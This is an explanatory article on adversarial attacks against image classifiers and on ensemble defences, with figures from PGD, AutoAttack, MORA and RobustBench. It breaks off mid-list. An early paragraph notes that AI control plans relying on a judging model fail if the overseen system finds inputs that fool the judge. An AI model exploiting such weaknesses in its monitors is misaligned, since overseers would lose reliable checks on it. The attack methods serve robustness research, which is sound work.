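# Ensemble and class-disentanglement defences for image classifiers, and whether robust MNIST classification is solved

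## Adversarial perturbations, decision boundaries and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a University of Iowa (2026) illustration, engineers added noise to a photograph of a giant panda and a neural network labelled the result a bubble, though any person still sees a panda. Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013, and no defence has removed it.

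An ensemble defence combines the predictions of several models, in the hope that one small change to an image cannot mislead enough of them at once. Class disentanglement splits an image, or the features a network computes from it, into a part that identifies the class and a part that does not, in the hope that the attacker's change ends up in the part the classifier ignores. Much of the evidence comes from MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. Robustness scores are far higher on MNIST than on photographs, but whether they mean that robust MNIST classification is solved remains an open question.

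AI safety researchers also care about adversarial examples, because many plans for controlling an advanced AI system use a second model to judge or train it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that such plans fail if the first system finds inputs that fool the second. Greater capability alone does not seem to remove this vulnerability. The essay describes an adversarial program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat image classifiers as a simpler version of the larger alignment problem, since both require good behaviour over a space of inputs far too big to check.

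### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values, and computes a raw score $z_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, so the two largest logits are equal there.

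For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ produces an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, which is measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm (not strictly a norm) is the number of pixels changed.

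A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows how much the choice matters. Its score is $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, and it answers "A" when the score is positive and "B" when it is negative. At $x = (2, 1)$ the score is $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$, so the attacker must lower it by 5.

| Norm | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Point reached |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | $5/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5/5 = 1$ | (1.4, 0.2) |
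| L-infinity | $5/(3+4) = 5/7 \approx 0.71$ | (1.29, 0.29) |
| L0 | one coordinate; the second must fall by $5/4 = 1.25$ | (2, −0.25) |

Under an L-infinity limit, where every coordinate may move by $\epsilon$, the best attack moves each one against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 784 inputs of equal weight $c$, the score falls by $784\,\epsilon c$. Random signs would shift it by only about $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon c = 28\,\epsilon c$. Choosing the direction of each change therefore makes the same change per pixel 28 times as effective, which is why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still misclassify an image with a faint adversarial pattern.

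The number 784 is the size of an MNIST image: 28 by 28 grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), showing one of ten digits. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3 in L-infinity. For any perturbation,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

so that budget permits an L2 change of up to $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$. An attacker can actually reach this figure, because every pixel has room to move by 0.3 in at least one direction. Yet an L2 budget of only 1 lets a single pixel go from black to white, a change of 1.0, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Neither budget contains the other, and a robustness score means little without its norm and its $\epsilon$.

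Most defences are also tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ values. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, about 0.03, which permits an L2 change of at most 1.74.

### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

For the linear classifier one formula gives the best attack. The logits of a deep network bend as the input moves, so the attacker has to search. The simplest search, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

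$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the budget after each step, which for L-infinity means clipping every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. In a typical CIFAR-10 setting, the attack starts from a random point in the budget and takes ten steps of 2/255. Without the projection, these steps could move a pixel by 20/255, well past the limit of 8/255.

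Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In adversarial training, each step runs PGD on a batch of images with the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch instead of the clean one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal one.

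PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry's group had some evidence that it comes close. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points and found many local maxima, far apart but all with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

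### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues explain, and papers that report "robust accuracy" nearly always mean this upper bound.

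A certificate is a proof that every perturbation in the budget leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. In the linear example, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can lower the score by at most $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$, which leaves it at 1.5 or more, so no perturbation within that budget can change the answer. Exact calculations of this kind are usually infeasible for large networks. Certification methods instead compute a pessimistic limit on how far the logits can move, or they prove robustness for a version of the classifier that averages over random noise. A pessimistic method will fail to certify some images that are safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

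RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, has one CIFAR-10 entry with both a proved robust accuracy (32.24%) and an accuracy under attack (32.64%). The entry is a small five-layer network, and its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. The tradeoff for this precision is a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for an undefended network.

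### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A weak attack can give an upper bound that is far too high. The usual cause is gradient masking, where the defence's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail to find them.

As a small example of this effect, suppose a defender adds a step to the linear classifier above that rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number before computing the score. Tiny changes to the input no longer affect the score, so the gradient at (2, 1) is zero and PGD never moves, which looks like perfect robustness. But if both coordinates fall by 0.51, the input (1.49, 0.49) rounds to (1, 0), the score becomes $3 - 5 = -2$, and the answer flips. Rounding has reduced the L-infinity distance to an error from 0.71 to just over 0.5, so the classifier is less robust than before, even though testing it with PGD would have suggested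 the opposite.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes defences that shatter gradients, such as rounding, from those that randomise them and those that evaluate a network so many times over that gradients vanish or explode. Attackers have a known way around each. For rounding, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real computation on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients. If that function returns its input unchanged, the gradient in the example is (3, 4) again and PGD finds the error in a few steps.

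Randomised defences need a different remedy. A defence that shifts or blurs each image by a random amount gives a different gradient at every query, and a step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. Expectation over transformation has the attacker maximise the average loss over the defence's randomness. Writing $f_t$ for the classifier under random draw $t$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f_t(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f_t(x),y)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{t_i}(x),y).$$

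The error in a gradient averaged over $n$ random draws shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so using a hundred draws instead of one cuts the noise to a tenth but takes a hundred times as much computation per step. Without this averaging, an evaluation mostly measures how noisy the defence is.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) was the first paper to apply these remedies systematically, and it circumvented seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Researchers then came to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence, but this did not fix the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper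 concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defender's own report of surviving an adaptive attack is therefore fairly weak evidence of robustness, and it is better evidence if the defence survives an outsider who wanted to break it.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current yardstick

Comparing defences across papers still requires a fixed test, and AutoAttack is the usual one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary (FAB), and Square Attack. One PGD version uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when a defence multiplies all its logits by a large number. Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that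 help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone does not stop it.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when someone finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.71% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. The undefended network scores 0.0% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images.

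The leaderboard corrects some robustness scores when further attacks lower them. MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying step to that same top model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% once evaluators used BPDA against the added step, so an apparent gain of a point and a half became a small loss. A defence built on neural differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples made on the ordinary network it started from. That attack relied on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another. Readers can miss these corrections. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard's models, names MeanSparse as the most robust and quotes the uncorrected 75.28%.

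Bunzel reports that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in this category, all published in 2024 or earlier, average 7.6 percentage points lower clean accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

The right ceiling for robust accuracy may also be below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much computation is used. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. In this small study, human accuracy on attacked images was also near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like their original label. On that estimate, the best defence trails people by about 16 points, a smaller gap than its raw score suggests. Closing the gap by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end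 processors.

### The variational autoencoder

Several disentanglement defences, and the classifiers that keep a separate generative model for each digit, use the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, trained together on images. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of a few random variables $z_j$. (This $z$ is the usual notation and is unrelated to the logits.) The decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of $z$. Because $z$ has far fewer dimensions than the image, the two networks can keep only what matters most for the reconstruction.

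The model assumes that images arise by drawing $z$ from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$ and passing it through the decoder $p_\theta(x\mid z)$. The probability of an image under this model, $p_\theta(x)$, would require an integral over every possible $z$, which is intractable. Training maximises the evidence lower bound instead:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}\ -\ \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}},$$

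where $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ is the normal distribution that the encoder outputs. The reconstruction term is high when decoded samples resemble the original; with Gaussian pixel noise it is, up to constants, minus the squared error. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another) charges the encoder for every bit of information it stores about the particular image:

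$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

A variable with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ carries no information and adds nothing to the KL term. One with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds $\tfrac12(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.39) \approx 0.82$. Weighting this term more heavily removes more information from $z$, so it is a natural way to control what a representation contains.

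The bound is lower than the true log-probability by the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the correct posterior $p_\theta(z\mid x)$. Nobody can compute this gap directly, so a classifier that compares the bounds of ten digit models is comparing approximations whose errors may differ in size. A defence that still samples from the encoder at test time is randomised, so a fair attack on it needs expectation over transformation.

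### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. In an influential account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute them to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images slightly until a network gave a chosen wrong label, relabelled the images with that label, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images well even though every training label looked wrong to a person, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this account also explains transferability. Independently trained models learn the same brittle patterns because those patterns help on natural data.

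Other accounts attribute fragility to high-dimensional geometry, most explicitly those of the Iowa group. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) proposed that fragility results from compression, such as the reduction of 784 pixels to ten scores on MNIST. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) developed this proposal into theorems, and the university reported on this later work in February 2026, when it was accepted at ICLR. The basic case has $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. The points lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a rule that picks the nearest point tolerates any L2 change up to half that distance, or about 20 when $d = 784$. A network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others can fail under a change of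 constant size, however large $d$ grows, because its decision between two classes can depend on only a few of the $d$ available directions. Its robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt d$ of the optimum. The basic proof covers linear networks on random data. Later theorems cover some non-linear networks, but the evidence for real photographs is experimental.

Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise and, for each class, sampled images that a trained network assigned to that class with over 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, these sets had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural images of a class span roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so every image has misclassified points near it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. This is a correlation, and adversarial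 training could plausibly produce both the higher accuracy and the lower dimension.

A more recent candidate explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in toy models that more interference makes a network easier to attack and that adversarial training reduces the interference. In a full-size network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on interference.

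Some of these accounts can be true together, but they have different implications for the two families of defence. If brittle patterns in the data cause adversarial examples, networks trained on the same images will tend to fail on the same perturbations, so an ensemble needs something that makes its members differ. Disentanglement would then have to remove patterns that do predict the class. Gao and colleagues think removing them is a mistake, because in their analysis a brittle feature can be part of a robust one, and a classifier needs the whole robust feature to be robust at all.

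## Ensembles trained so that their members fail differently

Averaging several classifiers makes an attack harder only to the extent that the classifiers are weak in different directions. Linear classifiers show how much there is to gain. Suppose two members compute scores $s_i(x) = w_i\cdot x + b_i$ with weight vectors of length 1, and both give an image the same positive score $m$, called the margin. An L2 change of size $m$ takes either member to its decision boundary. The ensemble averages the two scores, so its own score on the image is still $m$, but its weight vector is shorter than the members' vectors. If $c = w_1\cdot w_2$ is the cosine of the angle between the two, the ensemble's weights have length

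$$\left\|\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right\|_2=\sqrt{\frac{1+1+2c}{4}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

and its boundary lies at a distance of $m/\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Identical members ($c=1$) gain nothing, and orthogonal members ($c=0$) gain a factor of 1.41. For $K$ members with the same cosine between every pair, the distance is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}},$$

which is $m\sqrt K$ when the members are orthogonal. Eight such members push the boundary out by a factor of 2.83. An eightfold gain would take 64.

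Accurate members are unlikely to be orthogonal, because each has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Each weight vector can be split into a part that all members share and a private part. Averaging shrinks the private parts towards zero but leaves the shared part at full strength, so the gain levels off at $1/\sqrt c$ however many members the defender adds. With a cosine of $c = 0.25$, the distance can at most double. The brittle patterns to which Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples are probably mostly in the shared part.

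The gain also depends on the norm. Members with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and with a margin of 1 their ensemble has an L2 distance of 1.41, compared with 1 for each member. But the ensemble's weights are (0.5, 0.5), so its L-infinity distance is $1/(0.5+0.5)=1$, the same as that of either member. An attacker who may change every pixel can attack members that use separate pixels simultaneously, without a larger L-infinity perturbation. Members that use the same pixels with different signs can increase the L-infinity distance. With weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, it doubles from 0.71 for each member to 1.41 for the ensemble.

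In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has the same role as the weight vector in a linear model, but it changes with the image. Two members can therefore have orthogonal gradients at a test image and still share an adversarial example a short distance away.

### Four ways to make members disagree

Between 2019 and 2021, four groups published training methods meant to make ensemble members less alike. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) later attacked all four methods in *MORA*. They describe the methods' common aim as reducing transferability, so that an adversarial example made for one member does not fool the rest.

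Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), acts on the members' predictions. Members that disagreed about the most likely class would often be wrong on ordinary images, so ADP encourages disagreement only about the other classes. Let $f_m(x)$ be the probabilities from member $m$ and $f(x)$ their average. For each member, one removes the probability of the correct class and scales the rest to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the ensemble minimises

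$$\sum_{m=1}^{K} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x),y)\;-\;\alpha\,H(f(x))\;-\;\beta\,\log\det(V^\top V).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the ensemble's prediction, and the determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. Suppose two members both assign a picture of a cat 90% to cat, 8% to dog, 1% to deer and 1% to truck. Their vectors coincide and the determinant is zero. If the second member instead assigns 8% to deer and 1% to dog, the cosine between the vectors falls to 0.26 and the determinant rises to 0.93, with no loss of accuracy. Because the vectors are scaled to length 1, the determinant does not depend on how small the wrong-class probabilities are overall, and the entropy term keeps them from shrinking to zero.

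The hope is that a perturbation that pushes the first member towards "dog" will have less effect on the second, whose runner-up is "deer". But the objective does not constrain the gradients, which determine the distance to the boundary in the linear calculation.

The gradient alignment loss (GAL), which Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi proposed in 2019, acts on them directly. If $g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s loss with respect to the image, GAL adds to the training loss the term

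$$\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right),$$

which falls as the cosines fall. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the intended result as gradients that are diametrically opposed. Two gradients can be. Among $K$ gradients, the average cosine cannot go below $-1/(K-1)$, and at that value gradients of equal length add up to zero. Linear members in this position would leave the ensemble with no weights at all, so it could not classify anything. Deep networks can reach it at a particular image and remain accurate, because their gradients differ elsewhere. The ensemble's gradient then vanishes at the test image, which is a case of gradient masking.

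DVERGE, from Huanrui Yang and colleagues in 2020, works on the members' weaknesses. It starts with two training images, say a ship $x_s$ and a frog $x$. It changes the ship by at most $\epsilon$ until the internal features $h_j$ that member $j$ computes from it resemble those of the frog. The result still looks like a ship to a person but contains the faint patterns that member $j$ associates with frogs. Every other member $i$ then trains to call it a ship:

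$$x'_j=\arg\min_{\|u-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|h_j(u)-h_j(x)\|_2^2,\qquad \min_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\ne i}L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big).$$

DVERGE's training resembles adversarial training, except that the adversarial examples come from the other members. Any robustness it achieves is therefore not due to diversity alone. An older method, the "ensemble adversarial training" of 2018, similarly trained one network on perturbations made against other, fixed networks. Recent papers use the same name for adversarially training a whole ensemble.

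The fourth method, TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensemble), from Zhuolin Yang and colleagues in 2021, penalises both the similarity of the members' gradients and a lack of smoothness in their losses. A simple version of the bound that motivates it shows why both matter. Suppose the gradient of member $j$'s loss changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$ as the image moves. If an attacker takes a step of L2 length $\epsilon$ along member $i$'s gradient, member $j$'s loss rises by at most

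$$\epsilon\,\|g_j\|\cos(g_i,g_j)+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\epsilon^2 .$$

Orthogonal gradients remove the first term and smoothness limits the second. GAL has no control over the second term.

The bound covers an attacker who uses one member to fool another. An attacker who has the whole ensemble can step along the sum of the gradients. If $K$ members have orthogonal gradients of length $G$, that step raises every member's loss by about $\epsilon G/\sqrt K$. With three members, each loss rises 58% as fast as it would if the attacker targeted that member alone. The joint attack therefore remains possible even with perfect non-transferability, which weakens it by at most a factor of $\sqrt K$, as in the linear case.

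### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including ADP. They tested ADP's strongest model, which was built from small residual networks (ResNet-20). Pang's group had reported 48.4% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. The training objective gave no obvious reason to expect misleading gradients, but two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, ADP's reported accuracy (30.4%) was higher than that of an adversarially trained network (27.8%). PGD also tended to do worse from a random starting point than from the original image.

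The original attacks had taken only ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, which move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total. A pixel that starts at $-\epsilon$ can therefore return to its original value but cannot reach $+\epsilon$, which would explain why the random start weakened the attacks.

Tripling the attack's step size cut ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, beyond which more steps made no difference. Using three random starts per image cut it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr's group used the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

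The same study broke EMPIR, a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. EMPIR's accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 after 100 steps of PGD on the averaged probabilities. An ensemble with error-correcting output codes did little better.

Breaking ADP mostly took more steps and a second kind of attack. Yu and colleagues found that even AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of some ensembles, for two reasons. First, these defences usually average the members' softmax probabilities, and a confident member's probabilities barely respond to a small change in its logits. With two classes and a lead of $k$ for the correct logit, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ with $p=1/(1+e^{-k})$. That is 0.105 for a lead of 2 and 0.000045 for a lead of 10, so an attack on the average gets almost no gradient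 from a confident member. Second, the members are trained to have different gradients, which can cancel when added, so the sum can be small or point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, deals with both problems. At each step, it looks at every member's lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong class. Members it has already fooled get a weight of zero, and the others get a weight $\lambda_m$ equal to the effect that a change in their lead would have on the ensemble's lead. The attack then maximises

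$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(\beta\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m\lambda_m z_m\big)+(1-\beta)\,N(z_E),\;y\Big),$$

where $z_m$ are the member's logits, $z_E$ is the ensemble's output, $\beta$ sets the balance between them, and $N$ divides its input by the current lead so that the loss never becomes flat. The full version also aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

The attack often succeeds while most members are still right. On ensembles of eight, Yu and colleagues found that misleading three members was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits. Suppose three members call a cat a dog with 99% confidence and the other five prefer cat by 55% to 45%. The average probability of "dog" is then 65%. (CrossMax, a later rule for combining predictions, tries to limit the influence that a confident minority has here.)

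The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Each ensemble averages its members' probabilities. The "claimed" column gives each defence's published figure, except for TRS, where it gives a reproduced figure because no trained TRS models were available. ADP's claimed figures are lower than the 48.4% above, so the models or the attack settings must have differed.

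| Defence | Members | Clean | Claimed | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.88 | 29.12 | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| ADP | 8 | 93.48 | 20.20 | 9.22 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| GAL | 3 | 89.41 | 19.48 | 8.13 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GAL | 8 | 92.45 | 56.31 | 53.39 | 37.46 | 27.44 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99 | 47.42 | 44.49 | 30.58 | 25.26 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65 | 59.63 | 59.13 | 56.71 | 55.57 |
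| TRS | 3 | 70.02 | 19.71 | 14.01 | 8.46 | 7.60 |
| TRS | 8 | 73.01 | 23.64 | 18.02 | 16.51 | 15.64 |

ADP has almost no robustness under MORA, which is consistent with its training objective ignoring gradients. GAL with eight members lost half its claimed accuracy, and AutoAttack would have overestimated its accuracy by ten points. The exception is DVERGE, which kept 55.57% with eight members, close to its claim. Its accuracy also rose steadily with the number of members, as the linear calculation predicts. So some of the gain is real, but at a very small perturbation budget. Yu and colleagues report that most of these ensembles have accuracy at or near 0% by a budget of 0.02, well below the usual 8/255 (0.031).

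Robustness also depends on how the ensemble combines its members. DVERGE with eight members kept 60.49% under MORA when it averaged logits, 55.57% when it averaged probabilities and 46.10% with a majority vote. The linear picture suggests why voting is weaker, since an attacker needs an L2 change of $m\sqrt5\approx2.24m$ to turn five of eight orthogonal members but $2.83m$ to move the average to the boundary. Voting also produced the largest overestimate in the study, where ADP with three members appeared to keep 41.62% but actually kept 0.29%.

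Averaging logits removes the flat regions of the softmax, and AutoAttack then comes within about a percentage point of MORA on all four defences. Plain PGD remains weaker. On GAL with eight members, accuracy was still 53.67% under PGD, compared with 30.66% under MORA, so the members' gradients were steering the attack in poor directions even without the softmax.

### Adversarially trained members

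Any of these methods can be combined with adversarial training, which provides nearly all the robustness at the usual budget. Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles that had also been adversarially trained, using a budget of 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 42.65% with three members, 40.75% with five and 39.35% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.78% to 86.69%. Adding members thus slightly reduced robustness, although it had helped greatly at 0.01. When the ensemble averaged probabilities, AutoAttack and MORA agreed to within 0.1 points, so the defence no longer relied much on misleading gradients.

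In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared adversarially trained versions of the older methods, each with three ResNet-20 members, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 36.05% for ADP, 34.70% for GAL, 39.06% for TRS and 44.27% for DVERGE. The DVERGE figure is close to what Yu's group measured independently. The ADP figure is the most informative because, without adversarial training, ADP with three members kept only about 1% accuracy or less at a third of the budget.

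Their own method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), almost reverses the idea of training for disagreement. When two members of a three-member ensemble disagree about an attacked image, the third often decides the outcome, so CEAT makes the third member concentrate on those images. Let $h_B$ and $h_C$ be the probabilities that members B and C give the correct class on an attacked image $\tilde x$. While training member A, CEAT adds to the cross-entropy loss the term

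$$\mu\, e^{\mu\,|h_B(\tilde x)-h_C(\tilde x)|}\;\|f_A(\tilde x)-f_A(x)\|^2,$$

which penalises A for changing its prediction under attack. With $\mu=5$, an image on which B and C give 0.9 and 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one on which they agree. A similar term with its own coefficient, $\lambda$, pulls A's predictions on clean images towards the correct labels.

CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.75% on CIFAR-10 and 27.72% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best earlier ensemble in the comparison reached 47.71% and 22.32%. CEAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.74%. Using four members, or three networks of different depths, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack to about 53%.

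In the same paper's ablation, plain adversarial training of the ensemble, with a separate optimiser for each member and none of the new terms, already reached 56.36% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. This was about five points more than the best earlier method (51.44%) and over ten more than ADP, GAL or TRS. The collaborative terms added another three points, bringing accuracy to 59.25%. The comparison with earlier methods gives no sign that diversity terms help once the members are adversarially trained. It does not prove that they are harmful, because the training recipes differed in other ways, including the optimiser. It also lacks a single adversarially trained network as large as the three members together, which would show whether having separate members matters.

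There are also reasons to doubt that the last three points are real. The ablation reports only PGD and a close relative. When Li and colleagues increased $\mu$, accuracy rose under these weak attacks but fell slightly under stronger ones, including AutoAttack, which is a common sign of gradient masking. CEAT's accuracy is also 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a gap of 4.5 points for DVERGE. Li and colleagues did not try MORA or another attack designed for ensembles. Yu's results suggest that AutoAttack is fairly accurate for adversarially trained ensembles, so the 51.75% is probably not far wrong, but it does not come from an adaptive attack.

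### Smoothness works against diversity

TRS treats smoothness as a way to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between members, but later work complicates this. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), studied networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input. Lowering the constant made individual networks more robust, but it also made adversarial examples transfer between them more often, so an ensemble's robustness improved less than its members' did.

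The two findings are compatible. In the bound above, smoothness only shrinks the second term, so it prevents transfer if the gradients are already close to orthogonal. Attacks transfer more reliably between smooth members whose gradients point in similar directions, because an attack that works on one has a predictable effect on the next. Smooth functions that fit the same data may also have less freedom to differ from one another, but the measurements do not establish this as a cause.

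Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy is LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles). Each layer of a network amplifies some directions in its input much more than others. LOTOS compares corresponding layers in each pair of members and trains them so that the directions one amplifies most are directions the other amplifies little. It therefore constrains the weights and avoids GAL's weakness of relying on gradients at particular training images. Orthogonal layers still don't guarantee orthogonal gradients for the whole network, because the non-linear steps between layers can mix the directions again.

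### Many filters in front of one classifier

An ensemble doesn't need several full networks. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put four small trainable filters in front of one fixed, pretrained classifier, so that the members are four ways of preprocessing the image. Each filter consists of two small convolutions with roughly 900 parameters in total, and it adds its output to the original image. Four terms make up the training loss:

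- cross-entropy on clean images, through every filter;
- the squared cosine between the filters' own responses to random probe directions;
- the squared cosine between gradients of the final logits, again along random directions;
- the highest loss that any filter gives on PGD examples made against the bare classifier.

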